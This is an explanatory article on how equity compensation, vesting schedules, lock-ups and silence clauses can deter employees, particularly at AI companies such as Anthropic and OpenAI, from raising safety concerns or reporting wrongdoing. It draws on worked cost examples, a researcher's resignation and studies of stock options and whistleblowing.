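# Equity compensation and non-disparagement agreements as deterrents to speaking out

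## How equity pay and silence clauses work

Equity compensation is pay in shares, options or similar units instead of cash. A non-disparagement agreement is a promise not to criticise a company, even if the criticism is true and based on public information. Either can deter an employee who has seen wrongdoing or danger at work from speaking out, because doing so may reduce the value of their equity or breach the agreement. The deterrent is much stronger when a company links the two, so that an employee who breaks the promise risks losing the equity. Most research on the subject concerns listed companies and ordinary workplaces, but some of the largest sums are at AI companies, as was the best-known dispute, over OpenAI's exit agreements in 2024.

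### Pay in equity

Equity pay begins with a grant, a written award of a set number of units, usually stock options or restricted stock units (RSUs). An option is the right to buy a share later at a fixed price, so its value depends on how far the share's value has risen above that price. An RSU becomes a share, and the employee pays nothing for it. When Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sold shares to the public in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The public paid $83 a share, so the average option was worth about $80.

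Employees come to own granted equity over time, through a process called vesting. Most schedules open with a vesting cliff, an initial period of employment during which no equity vests. The usual arrangement at startups is four years with a one-year cliff, according to *Vesting* (2026), a guide from Carta, a company that manages share records. In the guide's example, an employee receives 192 options, of which 48 vest on the first anniversary and four more vest each month after that. Some companies vest equity quarterly instead. Orrick (2026), a law firm, calls the same four-year schedule the market standard and notes that an employee who leaves after two years gives back half the grant.

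Competition for staff has led some AI companies to shorten or drop the vesting cliff. OpenAI cut its cliff to six months in April 2025 and told employees in December that it would drop it, according to *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025). The stated aim was to let new employees take risks without fearing dismissal before they received their first equity. This helps someone who raises an awkward question in month five, but they still forfeit the unvested part of their grant if they lose the job.

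Each grant vests on its own schedule. In Carta's illustration, a person with one four-year grant from 2025 and another from 2027 is not fully vested until 2031, so an employee who receives new grants every year or two always has some unvested equity to lose. Employees who leave also have a limited time to buy the shares under their vested options, traditionally 90 days, although many companies now allow longer. Some RSUs vest only once the company also reaches a milestone, such as an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. An employee with such RSUs could work all four years and still have none of them vested.

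### Shares that the holder cannot freely sell

Vested shares in a private company are hard to turn into cash. OpenAI (2025) warned would-be buyers that any transfer of its equity, including a pledge of shares as security, is void without the company's written consent. Anthropic (2026) had a similar rule while it was private, which required approval from its board of directors. An employee with $2 million in such shares may therefore be unable to use them to pay a lawyer.

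Holders of shares in a private company have to wait to sell them until the company goes public, merges, or offers a sale itself, according to Carta's *Equity 101*. A company-run sale is often a tender offer, in which selected holders may sell shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic was planning a tender offer for some of its employees, at a valuation of at least $350 billion.

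Even after a company goes public, insiders can usually sell their shares only in stages, because they have agreed to a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell. In *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee*, Fore (2026) reports that Anthropic employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings.

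### What employees sign

On joining, a technology employee typically signs an offer letter and a Confidential Information and Inventions Assignment Agreement. Cooley GO, a law firm's website for startups, advises companies to get this agreement from every employee. It gives the company the rights to what the employee invents, and it contains a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a promise not to reveal information the company treats as confidential. The equity grant has its own paperwork, which may include a forfeiture clause that lets the company cancel equity or withhold pay if the holder does or fails to do certain things. Employers also put confidentiality rules into personnel manuals and codes of conduct, according to *Supporting Fair Competition by Reining in Non-Disclosure Agreements*, a policy proposal by Arnow-Richman, Carlson and colleagues (2022).

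Many of these duties outlast the job. DLA Piper, another law firm, tells employers to start any separation by checking what the offer letter, invention agreement, NDAs and stock awards already provide. The company may then offer a separation agreement, whose main term is a release of claims, in which the departing employee gives up the right to sue. The employee often makes other promises too. In Thomson Reuters' *Separation and Release of Claims Agreement (CA)*, a template for California employers, these include confidentiality and non-disparagement.

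Employees who sign a non-disparagement agreement usually get severance pay in return. In the layoffs covered by Fortune's *Non-disparagement agreements aren’t gag orders, but they are fairly standard during layoffs* (2023), Twitter was providing up to three months of pay and benefits, and Salesforce up to five. Employers usually ask for a signature before they pay. US employers often have no legal duty to offer severance, so an employee who refuses to sign gives up money the company did not otherwise owe. But if a forfeiture clause lets the company cancel vested equity when a departing employee refuses to sign, that employee loses pay for work already done.

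### Confidentiality, non-disparagement and secret agreements

Here, "silence clause" means any confidentiality or non-disparagement term that restricts speech. The two kinds of term work differently, as an example shows. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company skipped a safety test promised in its published policy.

Whether a confidentiality clause applies depends on where the information came from. Wharton's *Sample X NonCompetition Agreement* (2018), a sample contract on the business school's careers site, imposes a duty that lasts through employment "and at all times thereafter" and covers non-public information "whether or not marked" as confidential. Such a clause forbids the engineer from revealing the skipped test, whether she criticizes or defends the decision. It leaves her free to argue that the policy is too weak if she relies only on the published text.

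A non-disparagement clause takes that freedom away because it restricts statements based on their effect. Arnow-Richman and colleagues quote one used by the odd-job marketplace Task Rabbit, which covered disparagement "in any manner likely to be harmful to them or their business". The engineer's criticism of the policy could breach a clause like that even if every fact in it were true and already public.

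The third restriction is a ban on revealing that the agreement exists, which Arnow-Richman and colleagues describe as a frequent feature of NDAs. Under this ban, the engineer cannot explain her silence. A reporter who doesn't know she is under contract may conclude from her silence that she has nothing to report, and a job applicant who asks former staff what they signed will not find out.

In everyday usage, "NDA" can mean either a non-disclosure or a non-disparagement agreement. Arnow-Richman and colleagues class non-disparagement agreements as a particularly broad kind of NDA, and the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) uses "NDA" for both when it states that most private-sector US employers have them. A figure for "NDAs" may therefore include non-disparagement agreements that have nothing to do with secrets.

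Silence clauses often contain a carve-out, an exception for certain speech, such as reports to regulators. Some rights survive even without a carve-out. According to the National Law Review, a release cannot stop a US employee from filing a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission or the Department of Labor. An employee who reads only a contract without a carve-out will not learn this.

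### Four audiences for a concern

What the engineer risks depends on whom she tells.

She would usually go to her managers first. They are generally entitled to the information, so confidentiality rarely prevents her from telling them, and a private complaint does not affect the share price. But she risks losing her job, and with it her unvested equity. Her complaint may also have no effect if the manager who hears it is the one who skipped the test.

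A report to a regulator may count as a protected disclosure, meaning the law forbids retaliation for it, and companies write carve-outs for such reports more often than for other kinds of speech. Some employers have allegedly tried to control these reports anyway. In a 2021 complaint cited by Arnow-Richman and colleagues, California's civil rights agency alleged that the games company Activision Blizzard had pressured employees to sign away their right to speak to investigators, and had required them to notify the company before giving the agency information.

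An employee who is unsure whether a hazard is real has the most need of outside experts, such as academics, independent safety researchers or engineers at another firm, because she wants a second opinion before she accuses anyone. An ordinary confidentiality clause forbids that conversation if it involves inside information, and a carve-out for reports to government does not cover it. The law of protected disclosures can therefore leave her safer making a formal accusation to an agency than asking a professor whether she has misunderstood the problem.

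Silence clauses most restrict what people can say to the press and the public. Confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses both apply in full, and a public accusation is the kind most likely to lower the value of the speaker's own shares.

### The expected money cost of speaking

A simple formula puts these risks together:

**C = U + p(V + D) + (1 − p)sV + L**

- C is the expected cost of speaking, in money.
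- U is the unvested equity that the speaker loses.
- p is the chance, as the speaker sees it, that the company enforces its contract.
- V is the value of the vested shares the speaker holds.
- D is the damages the speaker would have to pay.
- s is the fractional fall in the share price that speaking causes.
- L is the speaker's legal costs.

The first term applies in full only if speaking ends the job, so an employee who sees an even chance of dismissal should count half of U. The second term covers enforcement, where the company cancels the vested shares and also wins damages. The third covers the case where the speaker keeps the shares but they lose value. It is multiplied by (1 − p) because cancelled shares have no value left to lose. Legal costs arise either way, since even someone the company never pursues will want advice before speaking.

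A hypothetical employee has $600,000 of unvested equity and $2 million in vested shares. She estimates a 10% chance of enforcement, $50,000 in damages, a 3% fall in the share price and $20,000 in legal costs. The table shows the cost of speaking out for her, for a former employee with the same vested shares, and for a former employee whose vested shares the company cannot cancel.

| Part of the cost | Current employee | Former employee | Former employee, vested shares safe |
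|---|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity (U) | $600,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Risk of losing vested shares (pV) | $200,000 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Risk of damages (pD) | $5,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Fall in share price | $54,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 |
| Legal costs (L) | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| **Total (C)** | **$879,000** | **$279,000** | **$85,000** |

In the last column the price fall applies to the whole holding with certainty, hence $60,000 instead of $54,000.

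Over two thirds of the current employee's cost of speaking is unvested equity, which she would lose even if no court ever reviewed her contract. The former employee's cost comes mostly from the company's power to cancel her vested shares. Because of that power, each percentage point she adds to p, her estimate of the chance of enforcement, raises her cost by $19,900 instead of $500. If she comes to think enforcement is as likely as not, her cost rises from $279,000 to $1,075,000, although neither the contract nor the law has changed. Lawyers call the result a chilling effect, meaning that people stay silent about things they could lawfully say because they fear the consequences.

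The values of s and p also depend on the audience. For a complaint to a manager, s is close to zero. For a report to a regulator, p should be low if the employee knows that the law protects her.

The sums in the invented example are small compared with those at the leading AI companies. OpenAI's stock-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, Fortune (2026) reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Fore reported that Anthropic's employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at the offering price, or roughly $44 million each. The largest holdings pull that average up. Cameron cited an estimate that up to 2,800 people held more than $10 million, at a company of around 5,300. If the former employee in the example had $10 million in vested shares and nothing else changed, the expected cost would be about $1.3 million.

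### Why a small chance of a large loss weighs more than its average

A 10% chance of losing $2 million costs $200,000 on average. Most people whose wealth consists mainly of that $2 million would pay much more than $200,000 to remove the risk, because each dollar matters more when they have fewer left. Losing a tenth of their savings would be disappointing, but they may lose their house if they lose nine tenths.

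A standard model, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, captures this by valuing wealth according to its logarithm. Suppose the former employee has $200,000 besides her shares, so $2.2 million in all. A 90% chance of keeping everything and a 10% chance of falling to $200,000 is then worth as much to her as a certain

2.2^0.9 × 0.2^0.1 ≈ 1.73 million dollars.

She would give up about $469,000 to avoid the gamble, more than twice its average cost. If she had $10 million in other assets, she would give up about $217,000, barely above the average. The model is crude, and people differ in how much they fear a loss, but anyone who dislikes risk would give up more than the average cost.

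People with a concentrated holding usually reduce their risk by selling some of it and buying other assets, but transfer restrictions and lock-ups prevent this. The holding's value can swing sharply even without a dispute. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the following day at $88.30, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

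The formula leaves out career, friendship and conscience. In a small industry, a reputation for disloyalty can do more harm than any lawsuit, and a fall in the share price also hurts colleagues who may be close friends. Conscience can favor speaking out, because a person who believes the danger is real would have to live with having kept quiet.

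## Equity that has not vested or cannot yet be sold

In the earlier example, unvested equity made up $600,000 of the $879,000 that speaking out would cost a current employee. She can lose that equity even if no contract mentions speech, because employees who resign or lose their jobs usually forfeit it, whether the reason was poor work, a better offer or a complaint about safety.

### Deferred pay as a bond

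In the 1970s economists explained why an employer might deliberately hold back pay. Gary Becker and George Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how to stop law enforcers from taking bribes when most bribes go undetected. They proposed a bond that new officers would in effect pay as an entrance fee. Officers would earn interest on it as extra salary and get it back on retirement unless they had been caught and dismissed. An officer close to retirement would then lose a lot if caught taking a single bribe.

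Edward Lazear's *Why Is There Mandatory Retirement?* (1979) showed that ordinary wages can do the same thing without an upfront payment. The employer pays workers less than they produce in the early years and more than they produce in the later ones, so workers in effect lend the firm money that they recover only by staying.

Unvested equity works in much the same way. Let g be what an employee gains by shirking, and q the chance that the company catches and dismisses her for it. If she cares only about the average outcome, unvested equity worth U deters her when

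**qU > g.**

If shirking is worth $30,000 to her and the company catches one shirker in ten, U has to exceed $300,000 to deter her. If she instead works hard but publicly criticizes the company's safety practices under her own name, the company is certain to notice. If she puts the chance of dismissal at 60%, her expected loss is $180,000, six times the $30,000 expected loss needed to deter shirking. A bond large enough to deter misconduct that is hard to detect therefore creates a much larger expected loss for an employee who criticizes the company publicly.

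Becker and Stigler's bond works as intended only if officers lose it for corruption and nothing else. An employer that dismisses critics makes the loss of unvested equity a penalty for criticism, even if it introduced vesting only to keep people from leaving. The employer also has a financial motive to dismiss them, since it keeps the forfeited shares, and that motive is strongest just before a large block vests.

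An employee who leaves can lose less than the value of her unvested equity, because that equity is pay for work she has not yet done. Suppose an engineer joins with a grant worth $800,000 that vests evenly over four years. After one year, $600,000 is unvested. If the share price has not moved and a rival would offer her the same pay, leaving costs her almost nothing. But if the price has risen fivefold, her unvested shares are worth $3 million, while the rival still offers $600,000 for the next three years' work, so leaving would cost her $2.4 million. Rapid growth can therefore create a very large financial incentive to stay, even if nobody planned it. The comparison also assumes that a rival would hire her, which is less likely if she is leaving because she accused her employer of wrongdoing.

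### The resignation of Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, gave up his unvested equity when he resigned in September 2026. He worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. In his resignation post, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward AI that improves itself.

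The day after the post, he described his finances to the news site Axios. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that its employees had to stay six months before any stock vested, so he left two months before he would have received any. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. He was answering a common suspicion that AI researchers talk about catastrophe because it makes their products sound powerful. The forfeiture makes that explanation hard to apply to him, at least as far as Anthropic's shares go, but it does not account for the attention he got. Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that his posts had already reached more than 100 million people overnight.

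He still held equity in OpenAI, a direct competitor of the company he had just left. But he criticized both companies in the same terms, and any harm to OpenAI's value would have cost him money.

Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of a specific breach, although the Axios headline called him a whistleblower. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that a company under pressure to race would later have to cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also thought that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pressing ahead. He called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure on it, though Stanciuc stresses that he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

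His case is therefore much better evidence about what a person can lose by dissenting than by disclosing a hidden fact, which would also have raised the question of confidentiality.

### The people who stayed

Coxon's resignation shows that unvested equity does not deter everyone, but it does not show how many people are deterred. If 50 of his colleagues shared his view but decided to wait for their shares, the public record would look the same as if none of them had shared it. Someone who stays silent for money has little reason to say so publicly and may not admit it in private.

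Coxon was also not typical, because his grant had had only four months to gain value. A colleague hired in the spring of 2025, when investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, could have held unvested shares worth many times their original price when the company listed at $1.5 trillion. Part of that rise reflects new money and new shares, so the price of each share rose less than the valuation. Coxon's OpenAI equity may also have given him some security, but Mills does not report its size or whether he had sold any.

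Some people who stayed did speak out. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as intended) at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Stanciuc reported that Hubinger also said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The Associated Press counted two current employees who publicly agreed with Coxon.

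If Hubinger holds a normal amount of equity for his position, his reply is evidence that equity does not silence everyone who holds it. But an employee risks unvested equity only by saying something that could end the job. Anthropic's leaders have warned about catastrophic AI, so Hubinger was probably fairly safe in agreeing that the danger is real. An employee who wanted to say that a particular manager had hidden a failed test would have had much less reason to feel safe.

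Anthropic may also hire people who respond less to money. It has asked job candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). One candidate wrote on the anonymous workplace site Blind that they had said they would not be happy, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. If the question identifies people who care less about money, equity should deter the company's staff less than one would expect from its value. But candidates who expect the question can prepare an answer, and even an honest answer given before the shares are worth millions is a poor predictor of what someone will do once they are.

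### Shorter cliffs

A vesting cliff gives a worried employee a reason to stay silent until the cliff date. If the $800,000 grant vests over four years with a six-month cliff, an employee in Coxon's position, four months in, gets nothing if she leaves now and $100,000 if she leaves in two months. If the same grant had vested monthly from the start, she would already own about $67,000 and would gain only about $33,000 by waiting, a third as much as with the cliff.

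According to Coxon, Anthropic still had a vesting cliff in September 2026, months after OpenAI told staff it would drop its own. Without the cliff, he would probably have left with some shares.

Removing the cliff has much less effect on the total at stake. In the example, the employee who leaves after four months forfeits $800,000 with a cliff and $733,000 without one, a difference of about 8%. The change mainly helps new employees who would otherwise put off a decision until the cliff date. After that date, monthly vesting gives them a small reason to stay each month.

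### Sales that the company controls

Employees whose shares have vested still depend on a private company to let them sell. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back shares from current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years. Each could sell up to 20% of their holding, capped at $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Huxiu's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that OpenAI completed a much larger sale in October 2025, in which more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of stock. That averages nearly $11 million each.

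Both sales were open to former employees. If only current staff may sell, someone who resigns in protest may hold shares worth millions for years and be unable to pay a mortgage with them. If former staff may sell too, that person gives up only the unvested equity. But former employees invited to one sale may not be invited to the next, and OpenAI's 2024 exit documents had raised the threat of exclusion from sales.

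### Anthropic's listing

A stock market listing takes away this control, since a shareholder can sell to any buyer once the lock-up ends. For most of Anthropic's staff that will take months. MarketWatch set out the first releases from the prospectus, the document that describes an offering to investors:

| Date | Shares released from lock-up |
|---|---|
| First trading day, November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
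| December 15, 2026 | Up to 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More shares become available for sale after each later earnings report, over about a year. The first-day shares belonged to directors and officers other than the founders, and to current and former employees and consultants. The releases from December to February include Class N stock, which mostly belongs to Anthropic's business partners, so the table overstates how quickly employees can sell. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

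Under the limits reported when the shares began trading, an employee with $2 million in vested shares could sell $200,000 on the first day and another $700,000 after the 2026 results, if the price held steady. The first sum alone is ten times the $20,000 of legal costs in the earlier example. But Huxiu reports that most ordinary employees have to sell through a 10b5-1 plan, which fixes their selling instructions in advance, and wait 60 days after setting it up before the first sale. If that rule also covered the first day, anyone who had not set up a plan by about September 20 could not sell that day. The seven founders did not have to wait, and each sold about $280 million of stock at the time of the listing.

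Under US securities law, a prearranged plan for selling shares, known as a 10b5-1 plan, protects a seller against a charge of insider trading only if she adopted it before learning important non-public information. If the news that her company skipped a promised safety test would matter to investors, the engineer in the earlier example cannot safely sell her shares, or set up a plan to sell them, until it is public. She therefore has to keep her shares because of the same information that makes her want to speak. A plan she adopted earlier can continue to run, so an employee who already has regular sales scheduled will be in a better position if she later finds something wrong.

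Like Anthropic, SpaceX is spreading out its share releases. It listed in June 2026, and its schedule runs to mid-2027, according to Reuters' *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

In principle, employees who own shares could also object by voting. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, which carries a vote on "certain limited matters" and no economic rights. But on general stockholder matters, a company that the co-founders own has 50.1% of the votes, so employees who disagree with the founders cannot outvote them.

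### Money as a source of independence

Equity that deterred employees from speaking out can make it easier for them to do so once they have sold it. A given loss matters less to someone with plenty of other assets. An employee who has already sold $10 million of stock can also pay a lawyer, and live for years without a salary if no one in the industry will hire her.

At Anthropic this could apply to many people. Fore, citing CNBC, reported that at least 400 early hires held stock worth $100 million or more at the offering price. If they sell even a tenth of it, most will never need another job. Early employees probably also know a lot about how the company makes decisions.

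Employees may stay quiet even after they have sold their equity. A rich employee who is unhappy can leave, and a quiet retirement is more comfortable than a public fight. Companies can also give valuable employees new grants, so that they again have equity to lose. Newly rich AI workers prefer to spend on property and on investments in startups, according to Huxiu, which cites the Wall Street Journal. A former researcher whose savings are in AI startups may still need the goodwill of the people she would be criticizing.

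Employees who plan to give the money away still face pressure to stay quiet. Huxiu reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in its program for matching equity donations. If an employee has promised shares to a malaria charity, forfeiting them would mean fewer children treated, and she might find that harder to accept than a personal loss.

On balance, the argument for independence seems sound for people who have sold a large part of their holding, but it has little force for those whose wealth is still in shares they cannot sell. Many of Anthropic's employees are in that position until spring 2027. Their shares have a public market price, but they cannot yet sell most of them.

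### Whether people leave and speak after vesting

If unvested equity keeps people quiet, departures and public criticism should cluster after vesting dates and sales. Mills writes that other AI researchers who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, did so after years of work and "presumably" after their stock had vested. That fits the theory, but Mills is guessing about their finances, and most people who have worked somewhere for years have some vested stock whatever their reason for leaving.

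The evidence on ordinary resignations is better. Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep (2018), in *The Option to Quit*, studied US companies that gave large option grants to a broad range of employees. Staff turnover fell in the years after a grant, then rose in the third year by about as much as it had fallen, so the options had delayed departures without preventing them. This finding applies fairly well to AI companies, which use similar vesting schedules, although much larger sums could lengthen the delay. It does not show that people who leave after vesting then speak publicly.

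When someone puts off raising a safety concern, most of the harm may come from the delay. If a researcher waits a year to report a flaw in a model, the company may have already released that model and two successors.

Anthropic's lock-up could be used to test whether holding shares that cannot yet be sold deters staff from speaking out, because the company set the early release dates in advance and independently of any safety dispute. Palazzolo raised the question of departures on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To an Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. To measure the effect on speech, a researcher would have to count public criticism by current and former staff before and after each release, and compare it with criticism by staff at an AI company that had no release at the time. A rise in resignations alone would not be enough evidence, since people also leave after a windfall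 to start companies or spend time with their children.

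## Whether owning company shares makes employees less likely to report wrongdoing

An employee who reports wrongdoing and keeps her job can still lose money, because bad news lowers the value of the shares she owns. This loss, sV in the earlier cost formula, arises even if she never signed a silence clause. But wrongdoing that stays hidden can also cost her money later as a shareholder, so owning shares does not always give her a reason to stay silent.

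### When a stake favors silence

Suppose an employee learns that her company has overstated its profits. If she reports it now, the share price falls by a fraction s. If she keeps quiet, she may be able to sell before anyone finds out, and then she loses nothing. Otherwise the truth comes out while she still holds the shares, probably after the overstatement has grown, and the price falls by a larger fraction S. Let h be the chance that she sells first. Counting only her shares, reporting now is better for her if

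**s < (1 − h)S.**

If reporting would lower the share price by 2.8% and later exposure would lower it by 30%, whether an employee gains by staying quiet depends mostly on her chance of selling before the wrongdoing comes out. If she can sell next week and is willing to break insider trading law, that chance is close to 100% and she gains by staying quiet. If she cannot sell for years and the chance is 50%, silence costs her 15% of her holding on average, compared with 2.8% for reporting. Restrictions on selling can therefore give a shareholder a reason to report early.

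The financial benefit of an early report gives employees who own shares less incentive to make one than its size suggests. All shareholders benefit whoever reports, but the person who reports bears the whole risk of dismissal, so each employee would prefer a colleague to do it.

When a share trades at $30, an option to buy it at $20 is worth $10 if exercised at once. A 2.8% fall in the share price cuts that value by 84 cents, or 8.4%. An option to buy at $40 has no exercise value to lose, but its holder gains if false accounts push the share price above $40.

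### What one disclosure costs a shareholder

*Whistle-Blowing* (Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal, 2010) found that share prices fell by an average of 2.8% in the five days around the announcement of a whistleblower's allegation. The table shows how much holdings of different sizes would lose from a 2.8% fall and from a hypothetical 30% fall after a very damaging disclosure. The holding in the last row is roughly the average for an Anthropic employee at the offering price.

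| Vested shares | Loss from a 2.8% fall | Loss from a 30% fall |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $560 | $6,000 |
| $200,000 | $5,600 | $60,000 |
| $2 million | $56,000 | $600,000 |
| $44 million | $1.2 million | $13.2 million |

The average fall of 2.8% is too small to explain why many employees stay silent. Few people would hide a fraud to save $560, and even an employee with $2 million in shares has more to fear from losing her job. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that whistleblowing harmed people's career prospects in 43–57% of the cases. If the employee in the earlier example put her chance of dismissal at 50%, her expected loss of unvested equity would be $300,000, more than five times the $56,000 she would lose from the fall in share price. Shareholders also put up with much larger price swings, as Anthropic's did in its first two days of trading.

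But the average covers only allegations that somebody made, so if owning shares deters people from making the most damaging disclosures, the average is too low. An employee also considers how her own disclosure would affect the share price. If she expects her evidence to cut it by 30%, she may reasonably hesitate, particularly if most of her savings are in the shares.

A whistleblower's colleagues would lose money too. A 2.8% fall from the offering price would have cost Anthropic's employees about $6.5 billion in total. Social pressure was a common obstacle for whistleblowers in the 30 cases, and it would probably be stronger when a disclosure costs each colleague $1.2 million on average.

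### Option grants at companies accused of misreporting

The best-known evidence that companies use equity to keep employees quiet comes from *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016), which examined US companies facing shareholder class actions over alleged financial misreporting. Columbia Business School (2016), where Rajgopal was a professor, describes a sample of 784 cases filed against 663 companies from 1996 to 2011, covering 1,243 years of alleged violations. The control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that had no alleged violation. The study also compared the accused companies' option grants with their own grants in other years.

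They measured the options that each company granted to rank-and-file employees, meaning staff below the top executives, as a percentage of all its shares. Posner, writing on a blog of the law firm Cooley, gives these averages from the study:

| Companies and period | Options granted, as % of all shares |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused companies, during the misreporting | 2.49 |
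| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67 |
| Control companies | 1.62 |
| During the misreporting, where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37 |
| During the misreporting, where no employee did | 2.44 |

The gap was similar for options that employees already held, which covered 3.47% of the shares at companies with a whistleblower and 6.14% at companies without one.

In a press article on the study, *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud*, Morris (2017) reported that companies granted 14% more options during the alleged misreporting than companies not accused of wrongdoing. The study's averages do not support this. The accused companies' average during the alleged misreporting was 2.49%, which is 54% more than the control companies' 1.62%. It is just under 15% more than the accused companies' own earlier average of 2.17%, so the 14% probably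 comes from that comparison.

The other press figure is correct. Companies without a whistleblower granted 78% more options than companies with one (an average of 2.44% compared with 1.37%). Readers could easily mistake this difference in options for a 78% drop in whistleblowing. The two averages must also come from a somewhat different set of companies or years than the overall figure of 2.49%, because both are lower than it.

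Morris reported that whistleblowers targeted only about 10% of the companies. The 1.37% figure may therefore be based on fewer than 70 companies, so a few unusual ones could have changed it substantially.

Rajgopal said in Columbia's press release that even a small increase in stock-based incentives can reduce the chance that an employee reports wrongdoing. But according to Posner, the paper acknowledges that the evidence is "circumstantial", because the researchers could not observe why employees did or did not report.

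### Other explanations for the pattern

In a discussion published with the paper, Richard Sloan (2016) argued that the evidence was "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He called for more research to rule out other explanations and to understand employees' motives.

One puzzle is how little money the average employee had at stake. Suppose a company is worth $2 billion and has 5,000 employees. If they hold options on 6.14% of its shares, the average employee's options cover about $24,600 of stock. At 3.47%, they cover about $13,900. A 2.8% price fall would cost the average employee about $300 more at the higher percentage than at the lower one. Even if the price halved, the extra loss would be at most $5,340. Managers would also be paying thousands of people to silence a few, since most employees have no information about a fraud, according to *When Employers Speak Up*,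 a 2026 presentation on witnesses in shareholder lawsuits. Finance staff, who are most likely to know about a fraud, may hold far more options than the average employee. That would make the theory more plausible, but company-wide averages cannot confirm it.

Growth could explain much of the difference from the control group. Young, fast-growing companies are often short of cash and pay staff in options. Their share prices also tend to fall sharply when growth disappoints, and shareholders sue after large falls. Before the misreporting, the accused companies were already granting 2.17%, against 1.62% at control companies, a difference nearly two thirds the size of the later gap.

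The fall to 1.67% afterwards may also have an innocent cause. The sample period includes the dot-com boom, when technology companies granted options freely, and a mid-2000s change in US accounting rules that made companies count options as an expense, after which many granted fewer. A simple before-and-after comparison would show a decline even at honest companies.

The rise during the misreporting is harder to explain by growth alone, but inflated share prices might account for it. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, cites earlier research suggesting that employers pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the company's value. False accounts encourage that optimism, so a company could grant more options simply because its staff overvalue them, which makes options a cheap way to pay.

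Causation could also run from options to misreporting. In *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019), Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western summarize their finding that increases in rank-and-file options were associated with more earnings management, which means presenting accounts or timing business to mislead investors. The effect came from business decisions, such as giving customers overly lenient credit or producing too many goods, rather than from accounting judgments. It was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker at companies with more independent boards. If options lead employees to help inflate profits, companies with large grants would have more misreporting even if managers never considered whistleblowers when granting them.

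Company size might explain the 78% gap. A company with 50,000 employees has many more potential whistleblowers than one with 500, and large companies usually grant a smaller percentage of their shares. Industry could matter too. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) studied reported frauds at large US companies from 1996 to 2004 and found that monetary rewards significantly affected who came forward. In that period, whistleblowers could claim part of the money recovered in frauds against the government. If companies that sell to the government also grant fewer options, they would have more whistleblowers whether or not options deter reporting.

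Call and colleagues may still be right, but the pattern would look much the same whether or not options discouraged reporting.

### Later studies of employee pay and fraud

Later research has focused more directly on the people who know about misreporting. *Rank-and-file accounting employee compensation and financial reporting quality* (Armstrong, Kepler and colleagues, 2024) used a private database of pay contracts for individual corporate accountants. An earlier summary of the research, *How Accounting Employees' Incentives Affect Financial Reporting Quality* (2022), reports that companies with relatively well-paid accountants tended to issue better financial reports, but that reports tended to be worse when the accountants' pay was contingent instead of fixed. Both relationships were stronger where senior executives had more incentive to misreport. This fits the idea that money tied to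 results makes staff less willing to resist their superiors. However, the research measured the quality of accounts, and an accountant can produce poor accounts without ever considering whether to report anyone.

Wu, Cao and Zhang (2023), however, found in *Do Non-Executive Employees Matter in Curbing Corporate Financial Fraud* that employee share ownership plans significantly reduced fraud at Chinese companies, possibly because employees with shares watch each other and their managers more closely. Companies introduced the plans at different times, which allowed the study to compare the change in fraud at companies that adopted a plan with the change at companies that did not, a method called difference-in-differences. *Keeping them honest*, a study of broad-based employee ownership, argues that peer oversight and greater voluntary disclosure make it harder for managers to falsify results.

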